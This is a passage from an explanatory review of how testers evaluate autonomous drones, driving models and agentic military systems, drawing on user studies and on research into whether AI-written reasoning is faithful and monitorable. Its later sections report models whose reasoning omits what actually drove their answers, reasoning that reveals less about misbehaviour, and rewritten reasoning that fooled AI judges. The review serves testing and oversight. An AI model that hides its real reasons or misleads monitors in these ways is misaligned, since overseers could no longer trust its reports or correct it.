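Siu and colleagues tested it with 62 adults and a simple grid-based game of capture the flag. Participants received a map and a specification, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could obey it. Each participant judged 30 cases. Some specifications appeared as raw formulas, some as English text with one condition per line, and some as decision trees.

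Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average. Random guessing would have scored 33 per cent, but approving every specification without reading it would have scored about 50 per cent, because half of them were valid. Participants preferred the English text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three forms.

Participants also tended to make the dangerous error of approving a specification that allowed a losing plan. They judged such specifications wrongly more often than correctly. Siu and colleagues suspect that many of them looked for one winning plan and approved the specification when they found it, without checking what else it allowed.

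Participants who knew more about formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind such specifications, tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 who rated themselves as familiar with these methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to matter in practice. A test team therefore couldn't have used participants' confidence to decide which judgements to recheck.

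In a follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tried to improve people's accuracy by making them work through examples. They recruited 55 adults and assigned most of them to three groups. One group only judged the specifications. The second had to draw three winning paths before approving a specification, or one losing path before rejecting it. The third did the same, but the software rejected any path that broke the specification.

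| Group | Correct judgements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the specifications only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. These figures can't be compared with the 45 per cent in the first study, because participants now had only two possible answers. After the researchers excluded people who gave up, each group had about 15 people, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of five points. Even if there was such a gain, a test team would have to decide whether it was worth twice the time.

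The exercise may have failed because three winning paths don't show that a specification is safe. In the group without feedback, participants who wrongly approved a bad specification were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it than participants who correctly rejected one. They apparently understood the rules well enough to find winning paths but then stopped looking for losing ones. One participant did look for losing paths, by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

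Testers can also look for faults in a drone's rules by asking how it could obey them and still crash. For example, CUSTD has a sensible-looking rule that a drone orbits when its battery is low. A tester who asks this question will soon notice that the drone will circle until its battery is empty unless another rule brings it home.

### Searching for examples

People seem to do much better when they can judge one example at a time. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a tool that searches recordings of an agent, in this case a simulated car on a motorway. The user chooses a starting situation, an ending and a condition from menus, and the tool plays matching clips. For example, the user can search for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and finishes in lane 4.

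The menus produce queries in a form of temporal logic, yet 38 people with no training in logic could use them. When matching queries with clips or written descriptions, they were right about 90 per cent of the time on four of the six questions, where guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time. Most of the remaining errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" and from misunderstanding the conditions on the middle of a clip. The task was easier than Siu and colleagues' because participants had to recognise one described behaviour instead of imagining every behaviour that a rule allowed.

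In a second study, thirteen graduate students had to find the trigger that changed a car's behaviour. In one version, the car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and then it tried to hit other cars. Eight students used the search tool, and five watched a fixed series of 40 clips an algorithm had selected as important. The students with the search tool did better. Amitai and colleagues watched them form theories about the trigger and use new clips to reject those theories.

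Thirteen people are too few to show how large the advantage is. But of the tasks in these experiments, this one is most like working out why a drone began to orbit, and the tool needs only recordings of behaviour. A tester with enough recorded flights could search for those in which a drone changed from searching to orbiting before its time limit. If the drone's battery was nearly full in any of them, a low battery cannot be the only other trigger.

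### Showing what the agent expected

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) presents explanations in pictures. The researchers trained agents to make coffee in a simple video game, always with the same layout, and then made them fail by changing something, such as moving an ingredient or blocking the way to it. They asked 70 people recruited online to work out what had changed.

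Everyone watched a video of the failure and saw four snapshots from it. A randomly chosen group of 37 also saw, next to each snapshot, a generated picture of the scene in which the agent would have done the right thing. Participants then chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

The group with the pictures named the cause correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the group without them. They did better in all four scenarios. In the hardest one, where the missing object was not needed for the recipe, only 27 per cent of them were right, compared with 3 per cent of the other group. They took about three and a half minutes per scenario, about as long as the other group, and reported less mental effort.

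An earlier experiment by Olson and colleagues gave a similar result. They studied an agent that played Space Invaders without being able to see its own ship. When non-experts saw altered scenes in which the agent would have acted differently, the share who identified the flaw rose from 57 to 90 per cent, according to *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that learn by trial and error.

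This is strong evidence that such pictures can help people find a cause when they already know something is wrong, but testers often don't know that. In the coffee experiment, the fault was in the agent's surroundings, not its software, and the picture nearly gave the answer away because it showed the scene before the change. The program that draws the pictures also trains alongside the agent, so a tester couldn't add it to a sealed drone.

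### Giving reviewers a procedure

The US Army developed the after-action review to help soldiers learn from training exercises. A facilitator leads the group through what was supposed to happen, what happened and why. Researchers at Oregon State University adapted it into After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI), for people assessing an AI agent. In two early studies by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, participants said the procedure helped them organise their thoughts, and some used it with the agent's explanations to show that the agent's predictions were false.

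*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) then measured how many faults people found with and without the procedure. The 65 participants had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games but had never taken an AI class. They watched an agent lose a game in which two sides build troops and try to destroy each other's bases.

Both groups received the same explanation, a diagram of the agent's planning. It showed some of the moves the agent had considered, the reply it expected to each, the position that would follow and its estimated chance of winning. The diagrams contained ten faults. In one, the agent predicted two new troops from a building that can produce only one per round, which most participants could have recognised as a fault from the rules of the game. The faults had occurred naturally, but the researchers exaggerated some after pilot participants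 failed to notice them.

The 32 people without the procedure could move around the diagram and report problems however they liked. The other 33 first had to say what the agent had done, why, and what they would change. They could then go through the rows of the diagram in any order, but had to finish each row before starting another. They answered the same questions about each problem they reported, and could give it a label.

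| | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that identified real faults | 18% | 12% |

The procedure nearly tripled the share of faults found, and it helped with all ten faults. The accuracy of the reports also rose slightly, so participants had not simply reported everything they saw. But even with the procedure, they missed more than three-quarters of the faults, and most of their reports were wrong.

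The experiment shows that people given an explanation but no method for reviewing it can overlook nearly everything wrong with it. It doesn't show that the explanation helped, because every participant had one. Khanna and colleagues also changed several things at once, so their results don't show whether the questions, the rule about finishing each row or the labels made the difference. Participants with the procedure spent more time on the task, and some of the gain may come from the extra time alone.

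*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a tool that could support an after-action review. It plays synchronised video from the viewpoints of a person and an AI agent on the same team, and the person can ask a language model about the agent's decisions. In the paper's example, the agent keeps chopping wood after its teammate has enough, and the teammate asks which branch of its decision tree it was following. The language model relies on a document that describes how the agent makes decisions, so a tester with a sealed drone would first have to work out how the drone makes its decisions.

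### When the drone's explanation is wrong

In the experiments with coffee and strategy games, participants knew that the agent had failed. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) tested whether people notice a mistake when the drone's explanation presents it as fact. They made five videos of simulated missions on Drone Response, the search-and-rescue system later tested with SaFUZZ. Each video lasted about 90 seconds and showed a map, drone footage, and messages, such as one explaining that a drone was flying lower and slower because of mist.

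The main participants were 78 online workers without drone expertise, who each watched one of five videos. Seven people with one to five years' drone experience, including pilots, developers and researchers, watched all five. The table gives the online workers' results.

| What happened in the video | Questions about the mission answered correctly | Median workload score |
|---|---|---|
| One drone mistook an object for a person and tracked it | 23% | 66 |
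| One drone correctly reported mist | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| Two drones reported events, one wrongly, with brief explanations | 39.5% | 86 |
| Two drones reported events, one wrongly, with detailed explanations | 32% | 84.5 |
| Two drones reported events, both correctly | 49% | 74 |

The workers who watched the drone track the supposed person reported the lowest workload and gave the fewest correct answers. Most of them (87.5 per cent) understood what the drone was doing, so the explanation succeeded by that measure. Mistakenly believing there was a person may account for several of their wrong answers, since anyone who believed this would also have thought the drone was right to follow. Experience did not help much, as five of the seven experts also accepted the false detection. When two drones reported events with brief explanations, only two of the seven experts noticed that one report was wrong.

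Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that the explanations made people more inclined to accept the drones' decisions without question. Their results fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because every video had an explanation. Someone watching the same footage without one might also have taken the object for a person. To measure the effect of the explanations, the researchers would have needed a group that saw the drone change course without being told why.

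Other studies suggest that explanations do little to prevent misplaced trust. In the coffee experiment, people who saw the pictures reported more trust than those who did not, although everyone had just watched the agent fail four times. At least one question was about "the tool", so some people may have been rating the pictures instead of the agent. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of experiments on explainable AI in which people performed very poorly even when they reported more understanding and trust.

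*Who Should I Believe?* (2025) describes a study of a home healthcare robot whose information contradicted a person's memory. Participants tended to follow the robot, many of them even when they suspected that it had malfunctioned or been tampered with. This happened whether the robot revealed a little or a lot about its information. Trust can also depend on how a robot presents its failures. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), people's ratings varied with how aware the robot seemed of its failure. A test team should therefore not treat higher trust after an explanation as evidence that people understand the system better.

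### What explanations cost during a live test

The aids that worked best gave people two things to compare. People compared the expected scene with the real one in the coffee experiment, the agent's predictions with the rules in the strategy game, and a theory with new clips when using the search tool. They can also check a drone's message that it has detected a person against the drone's video, but they have to do so while the mission continues.

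Most of the online workers who saw a single event checked the video or said they wanted to. When two drones reported events at once and one was wrong, only about 20 per cent said they had looked at both videos. The most common complaint was that things happened too fast. One worker was so busy making sure two drones would not collide that they never checked whether the reported mist was real.

Workers seemed to understand less when explanations were more detailed. Of those given brief explanations, 64 per cent understood both events and the drones' responses, compared with 48 per cent of those given detailed ones. Different people watched the two videos and the groups were small, so this is only weak evidence that brevity helps. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend showing no more than four important facts at once and giving priority to decisions that are uncertain or could endanger the mission.

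Still images from the drone's camera also appeared next to the explanation, so that people could check it without looking across the screen. This takes less attention, but some workers looked at the images instead of the live video. An image that the drone's software selects to support its own decision is a weaker check than the full video.

AAR/AI would be far too slow for a live run, since participants could spend up to 40 minutes on each of two decisions. Searching through clips also takes time and requires a specific question. During the flight, the best explanation for a tester is probably a short message that gives the drone's mode, the reason for it and the one measurement that would contradict that reason, such as "orbiting, low battery, check voltage". Testers can use the longer methods after the drone has landed.

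### Nobody has tried this on testers

None of these experiments used professional testers of autonomous systems. The seven drone experts come closest, but they watched recorded videos and could not intervene. Homaifar and colleagues' 2021 paper on DIPT reports no experiment with users, so it gives no evidence that DIPT helps testers find more faults.

Professional testers might do better than these participants because they know their systems, expect faults, and can run another test when unsure. But they might also share the weaknesses of the experts in these studies, who were confident when wrong or accepted that a person was present when no one was. The experiments can't show which is more likely.

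Rachum and colleagues propose a cheaper trial in which a language model takes the developer's place. The model would receive an explanation tool and a deliberately broken agent, such as a cooling controller whose temperature sensor reads five degrees too high. It would then repair the agent, and its score would depend on how well the agent performed compared with agents repaired without the tool. The researchers have published the design but no results yet. The trial would suit developers better than testers, because the model could score well by retraining the agent without identifying the fault. Rachum and colleagues also accept that a tool that helps a language model may not help a person.

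In a direct trial of DIPT, one group of testers would get the usual telemetry and another would get the same telemetry with DIPT's explanations. Both groups would have the same time to review a mix of normal flights and flights with planted faults. DIPT's explanation should be wrong for some of the faulty flights, because the tool's benefit depends on how testers respond to wrong explanations.

Suppose testers find 50 per cent of the faults with telemetry alone. With DIPT, they find 70 per cent when its explanation is right but only 30 per cent when it is wrong, because a plausible reason stops them from looking further. If DIPT is right about 80 per cent of the faulty flights, they will find 62 per cent of the faults. If it is right about half of the flights, they will find 50 per cent, the same as with telemetry alone, and if it is right about fewer than half, they will find less than 50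 per cent.

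## Can a system that gives its own reasons be believed?

Some autonomous systems now write out their reasons as they act. A driving model might write that it is slowing for a red light, and then brake. A tester can then read what the model supposedly detected and what it was about to do, instead of inferring both from the car's movements. But the explanation is also an output of the system under test, so it can be wrong.

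*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip maker Nvidia, describes a driving model of the same name. It is a vision-language-action model, meaning it takes in camera images, writes text and plans movement. At each planning step, it processes the last two seconds of video and the car's recent motion, then writes its reasoning. A second network then plots the car's path for about the next six seconds as a series of 64 points, using the written reasoning, the processed images and the motion history as inputs. The reasoning can shape the path, but the network could also work out the path from the images without using the reasoning.

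The model's training is another reason for caution. Nvidia taught it to write reasons using 700,000 clips of recorded driving, each paired with an explanation that a person or another AI model wrote after the drive. The AI labellers looked for causes in two seconds of video, then used the next six seconds to establish what the car had done. The driving model therefore learned to explain driving as an outside observer would, and nothing in this stage forced it to describe its own computation.

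A reason written after the action is even weaker evidence, because it cannot have influenced the action. If a tester asks a drone's language model why the drone turned back ten minutes ago, the model can only reconstruct a reason from the same records the tester has, unless the drone stored its reasoning at the time.

### Testing a stated reason

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves a system's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the system chose its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, writing about a junction might help a model drive through it safely, even if the model gives the wrong reason for slowing down.

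A tester checks for faithfulness by changing something that ought to matter, then looking at both the action and the stated reason. Suppose a search drone with a language-model planner turns for home and writes, "Returning because the battery is at 19 per cent." The tester reruns the scenario in a simulator with the battery at 80 per cent and everything else the same.

| What the drone does now | What it writes now | What the tester can conclude |
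|---|---|---|
| Keeps searching | Nothing about a low battery | The battery mattered, as the drone had written |
| Keeps searching | The battery is low | The battery mattered, but the text does not follow the battery reading |
| Turns for home | The wind is too strong | The wind was a second cause, or the drone produces a reason for whatever it does |
| Turns for home | The battery is low | The stated reason is false in this run and doubtful in the first |

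The tester can also look for causes that the drone leaves out, by changing something it has not mentioned. Anthropic researchers did this with language models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models are now old, but the same test would work just as well on a drone. The hint could be an old note from an operator, stored in the drone's memory, saying that the north side of the area is dangerous. If the drone avoids the north side only when the note is there, and its explanation mentions only the wind, it has left out the cause.

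Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI built a larger set of tests, described in *Monitoring Monitorability*, to measure what a reader can learn from a model's reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which reuses six of these tests, explains how they work. A second model reads the reasoning without the final answer and predicts something about the first model's behaviour. In one test, the first model has information about a user in its memory, and the second must detect whether that information influenced a recommendation. Guan and colleagues found that reading the reasoning exposes misbehaviour better than watching actions alone, and that longer reasoning is usually more revealing. They describe the leading models as generally but not perfectly monitorable.

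A faithfulness result for one version of a model is weak evidence about the next, because training can change how much a model's reasoning reveals. Guan and colleagues warn that reasoning could become less revealing if developers change their training methods or data, or build larger systems. OpenAI's system card for its Astra model, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs. Training can also make reasoning more revealing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes extra training after which a model's reasoning on programming tasks more often described the strategy its program really used.

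### Do the words match the driving?

It is easier to check whether the car does what the text describes. Nvidia's researchers convert the planned path into simple manoeuvres, such as braking or steering left, and extract the intended manoeuvre from the text. Fixed rules then compare the two manoeuvres. The score is 1 if they match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the rules cannot interpret the text.

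The researchers also used this score as a reward in training. The table gives their results for a small version of the model. Another AI model graded the reasoning by comparing it with a reference explanation.

| Training | Grade for reasoning (out of 5) | Agreement between text and path | Close encounters with other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With a reward for good reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
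| With a further reward for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With a further reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

In the second row, the reasoning improved by almost half but agreed less with the driving, which is a concern for anyone who judges a system by how sensible its reasons are. Rewarding agreement fixed the drop in agreement, but close encounters rose slightly until the researchers also rewarded safety.

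Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, checked a later and larger model, Alpamayo 1.5, by hand. They collected 150 written reasons from simulated drives, each paired with a planned path. They first judged each reason without looking at the path, and called it reliable if it was true of the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. A hundred passed. Of the 50 that failed, 43 included a claim that the images did not support, such as placing a vehicle directly ahead when it was in the next lane. The model gave reliable reasons 61 times out of 75 for routine lane keeping, but only 16 times out of 42 for changing lanes.

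Yu and colleagues then compared the 100 reliable reasons with the paths and found that 74 matched. So the model gave a sound reason and planned a path that carried it out in only 74 of the original 150 cases, about half. The team had chosen scenes for variety, so the share could be quite different in everyday traffic.

A mismatch between a path and its stated reason can still warn a tester of danger, even if the tester doesn't believe the reason. Among the reliable reasons, 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones. However, in a separate set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, five matched their reasons perfectly, and no check of agreement could be expected to catch them.

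Agreement is also hard to measure automatically. In one case, the text called for a nudge to the left and the car did move left within its lane, but the road curved, so it finished 6.58 metres to the right of its original heading. A rule-based matcher that Yu and colleagues built with Nvidia's list of manoeuvres found 9 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 13 of the 74 matches. When they gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the path's position relative to the lane, it found 21 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 matches. Nvidia's own rules may work better, but its figure of 0.85 still depends on a kind of measurement that can miss most mismatches.

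Foutter and colleagues checked more of the reasoning by dividing it into a description of the scene, a justification and a decision. An AI judge then made five checks, including whether the description fitted the scene and whether the path fitted the justification. They tested models on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany. A model trained only to follow expert drivers' paths passed all five checks 43 per cent of the time. A model also trained for consistency passed them 61 per cent of the time, and its average path error was only slightly larger, at 4.32 metres compared with 4.17. But Foutter and colleagues point out that a model can pass every check and still compute its path without using the words.

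### Do the words steer the driving?

A model's text and its driving can agree because both respond to the same image. To test whether the text itself affects the driving, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber ran driving models in a simulator for *VLADriveBench* (2026), replacing the models' text with their own and keeping every other input the same. As a control, they replaced some texts with identical copies, which changed nothing.

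ORION had looked the most trustworthy of the models when judged only by how often its text and driving agreed. As it approached a stopped car in its lane, 10 to 20 metres away, the two agreed 92 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. Much of Alpamayo's disagreement arose because it had already slowed to a crawl while its text still called for slowing down.

Nguyen and colleagues took a text that ORION had written when it braked and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. The distance ORION planned to travel in the next three seconds shrank in 82 per cent of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect, and replacing the whole text with the repeated word "depicts" nearly doubled it. The text influenced ORION's driving regardless of its meaning, so a tester could learn nothing from it about why ORION braked.

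Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the inserted text. When the researchers inserted a reason that mentioned a car ahead, although the road was empty, it travelled 20 metres less than usual in about six seconds. This makes its text better evidence, but a false reason can also cause an accident. When the researchers inserted text saying that the road was clear, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three out of four. It still stopped for a stationary car in every trial. With its own text, it had stopped every time.

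The effects on Alpamayo are probably larger than they would be on a real road. The model learned from real video, and the simulator's unfamiliar images may have made it rely more on the text. ORION had trained on images from this simulator, so its results don't have the same weakness.

Foutter and colleagues used an AI image tool to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes, so that each called for a new reason and a new path. Alpamayo 1.5 gave a suitable reason in 16.9 per cent of cases and planned a suitable path in 15.4 per cent. It did both, with the path following from the reason, in only 4.6 per cent. In one scene, it wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down. The model trained for consistency scored 7.6 per cent on the combined measure, which Foutter and colleagues describe as 1.6 times better, though the difference is about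 two scenes. None of the models had trained on AI-generated images, so these low rates are a poor guide to how they drive in ordinary traffic.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) combines the two approaches. It has a model identify the objects causing its current behaviour, including in scenes with eye-catching objects that have no effect. It then tests whether the planned path changes correctly when the scene changes.

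### Testing a system that chooses its own steps

A driving model writes a short reason for each path. An agentic system is a language model that uses memory and tools to pursue a goal over many steps, and it may delegate work to other agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and identifies eight assumptions behind them, all of which agentic systems weaken.

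| What established testing assumes | How an agentic system weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | It combines actions in ways nobody listed |
| Testers can specify the inputs | It chooses its own sources during a run |
| The connected tools and platforms stay the same | It can gain tools and agents after approval |
| Repeated trials sample one stable process | Small differences build up from step to step |
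| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Its memory changes its behaviour without a software update |
| The objective stays fixed | It can reorder its priorities |
| Tests of the parts predict how they behave together | One agent's output becomes another's input |
| An operator can supervise it | It can act too fast, or too obscurely, for anyone to follow |

In one example, a system coordinating several levels of command suddenly changes its priorities. It may have received new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and its output is the same either way.

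Richard and colleagues propose replacing one broad claim that a system is safe with ten narrower claims that testers can support. For instance, the team might claim only that the system is dependable in one role under stated conditions, or that software checks the system's most consequential actions against written rules and blocks any that break them. Testers would also judge the whole sequence of steps, because an unsafe plan can still produce an acceptable final answer.

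To detect a change in behaviour, the team first repeats the same task many times from the same starting memory to measure how much the system normally varies. If later behaviour falls outside that range, the team can look for the cause in three ways. The team can trace which memories and tools the system used. It can replay the run with every recorded model response and tool output, changing one of them. Or it can vary the memory while keeping the rest of the scenario fixed, and include a run with no memory for comparison. In the command example, the team could remove the new intelligence report and see whether the priorities still change. This third method works best if the system labels each memory with its source when storing it, which few systems do.

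These proposals are more a research plan than a tested method. Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from documents and the properties of agentic systems, and ran no trials. They leave the assessment of human supervision to later work. Many of the techniques come from recent preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control.

### Evidence or testimony?

Written reasons are useful because they can contain information a tester would struggle to get any other way. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, describes reasoning in human language as a unique opportunity for safety, though an imperfect and possibly fragile one. In the command example, a tester who read a sentence about the new intelligence report would know where to look first. A written reason can also include a cause that the test team had not thought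 of, which a tool with a fixed list of triggers cannot do.

The argument against relying on a system's stated reasons is that they come from the system being tested. Models often fail to mention a hint that changed their answer, and ORION's text closely matched its driving, even though the meaning of the text did not influence the driving. Fluent reasoning can also distort a reader's judgement. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rewrote an agent's reasoning but left its actions unchanged, and the false-positive rate of the AI models judging it rose by up to 90 per cent.

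The experiments support treating the text as testimony, which can be wrong but is still very useful because a tester can check most of what a drone writes. To avoid being swayed, the tester should judge the drone's actions before reading its reasons. If the drone gives a low battery as its reason for turning back, the tester can compare that with the logged voltage, check that the drone really flew home, and rerun the flight with a full battery. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends a similar approach to monitoring, which it describes as a sequence of five conditions in which the earliest unmet condition shows where monitoring first failed. If the logged voltage was normal, the tester knows that the stated reason is wrong and can look for another cause before spending time on reruns.

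Testers also need the original text of the reasoning, which they may not get. *Beyond Training* (2026) records that in May 2026 OpenAI gave outside users only summaries of its models' reasoning, and that some Anthropic models left the reasoning out by default. A summary can omit a cause that the full reasoning included. A team buying a drone built on such a model should require the supplier to store the full reasoning with the time of each step, so that testers can check what the drone had written before it turned.
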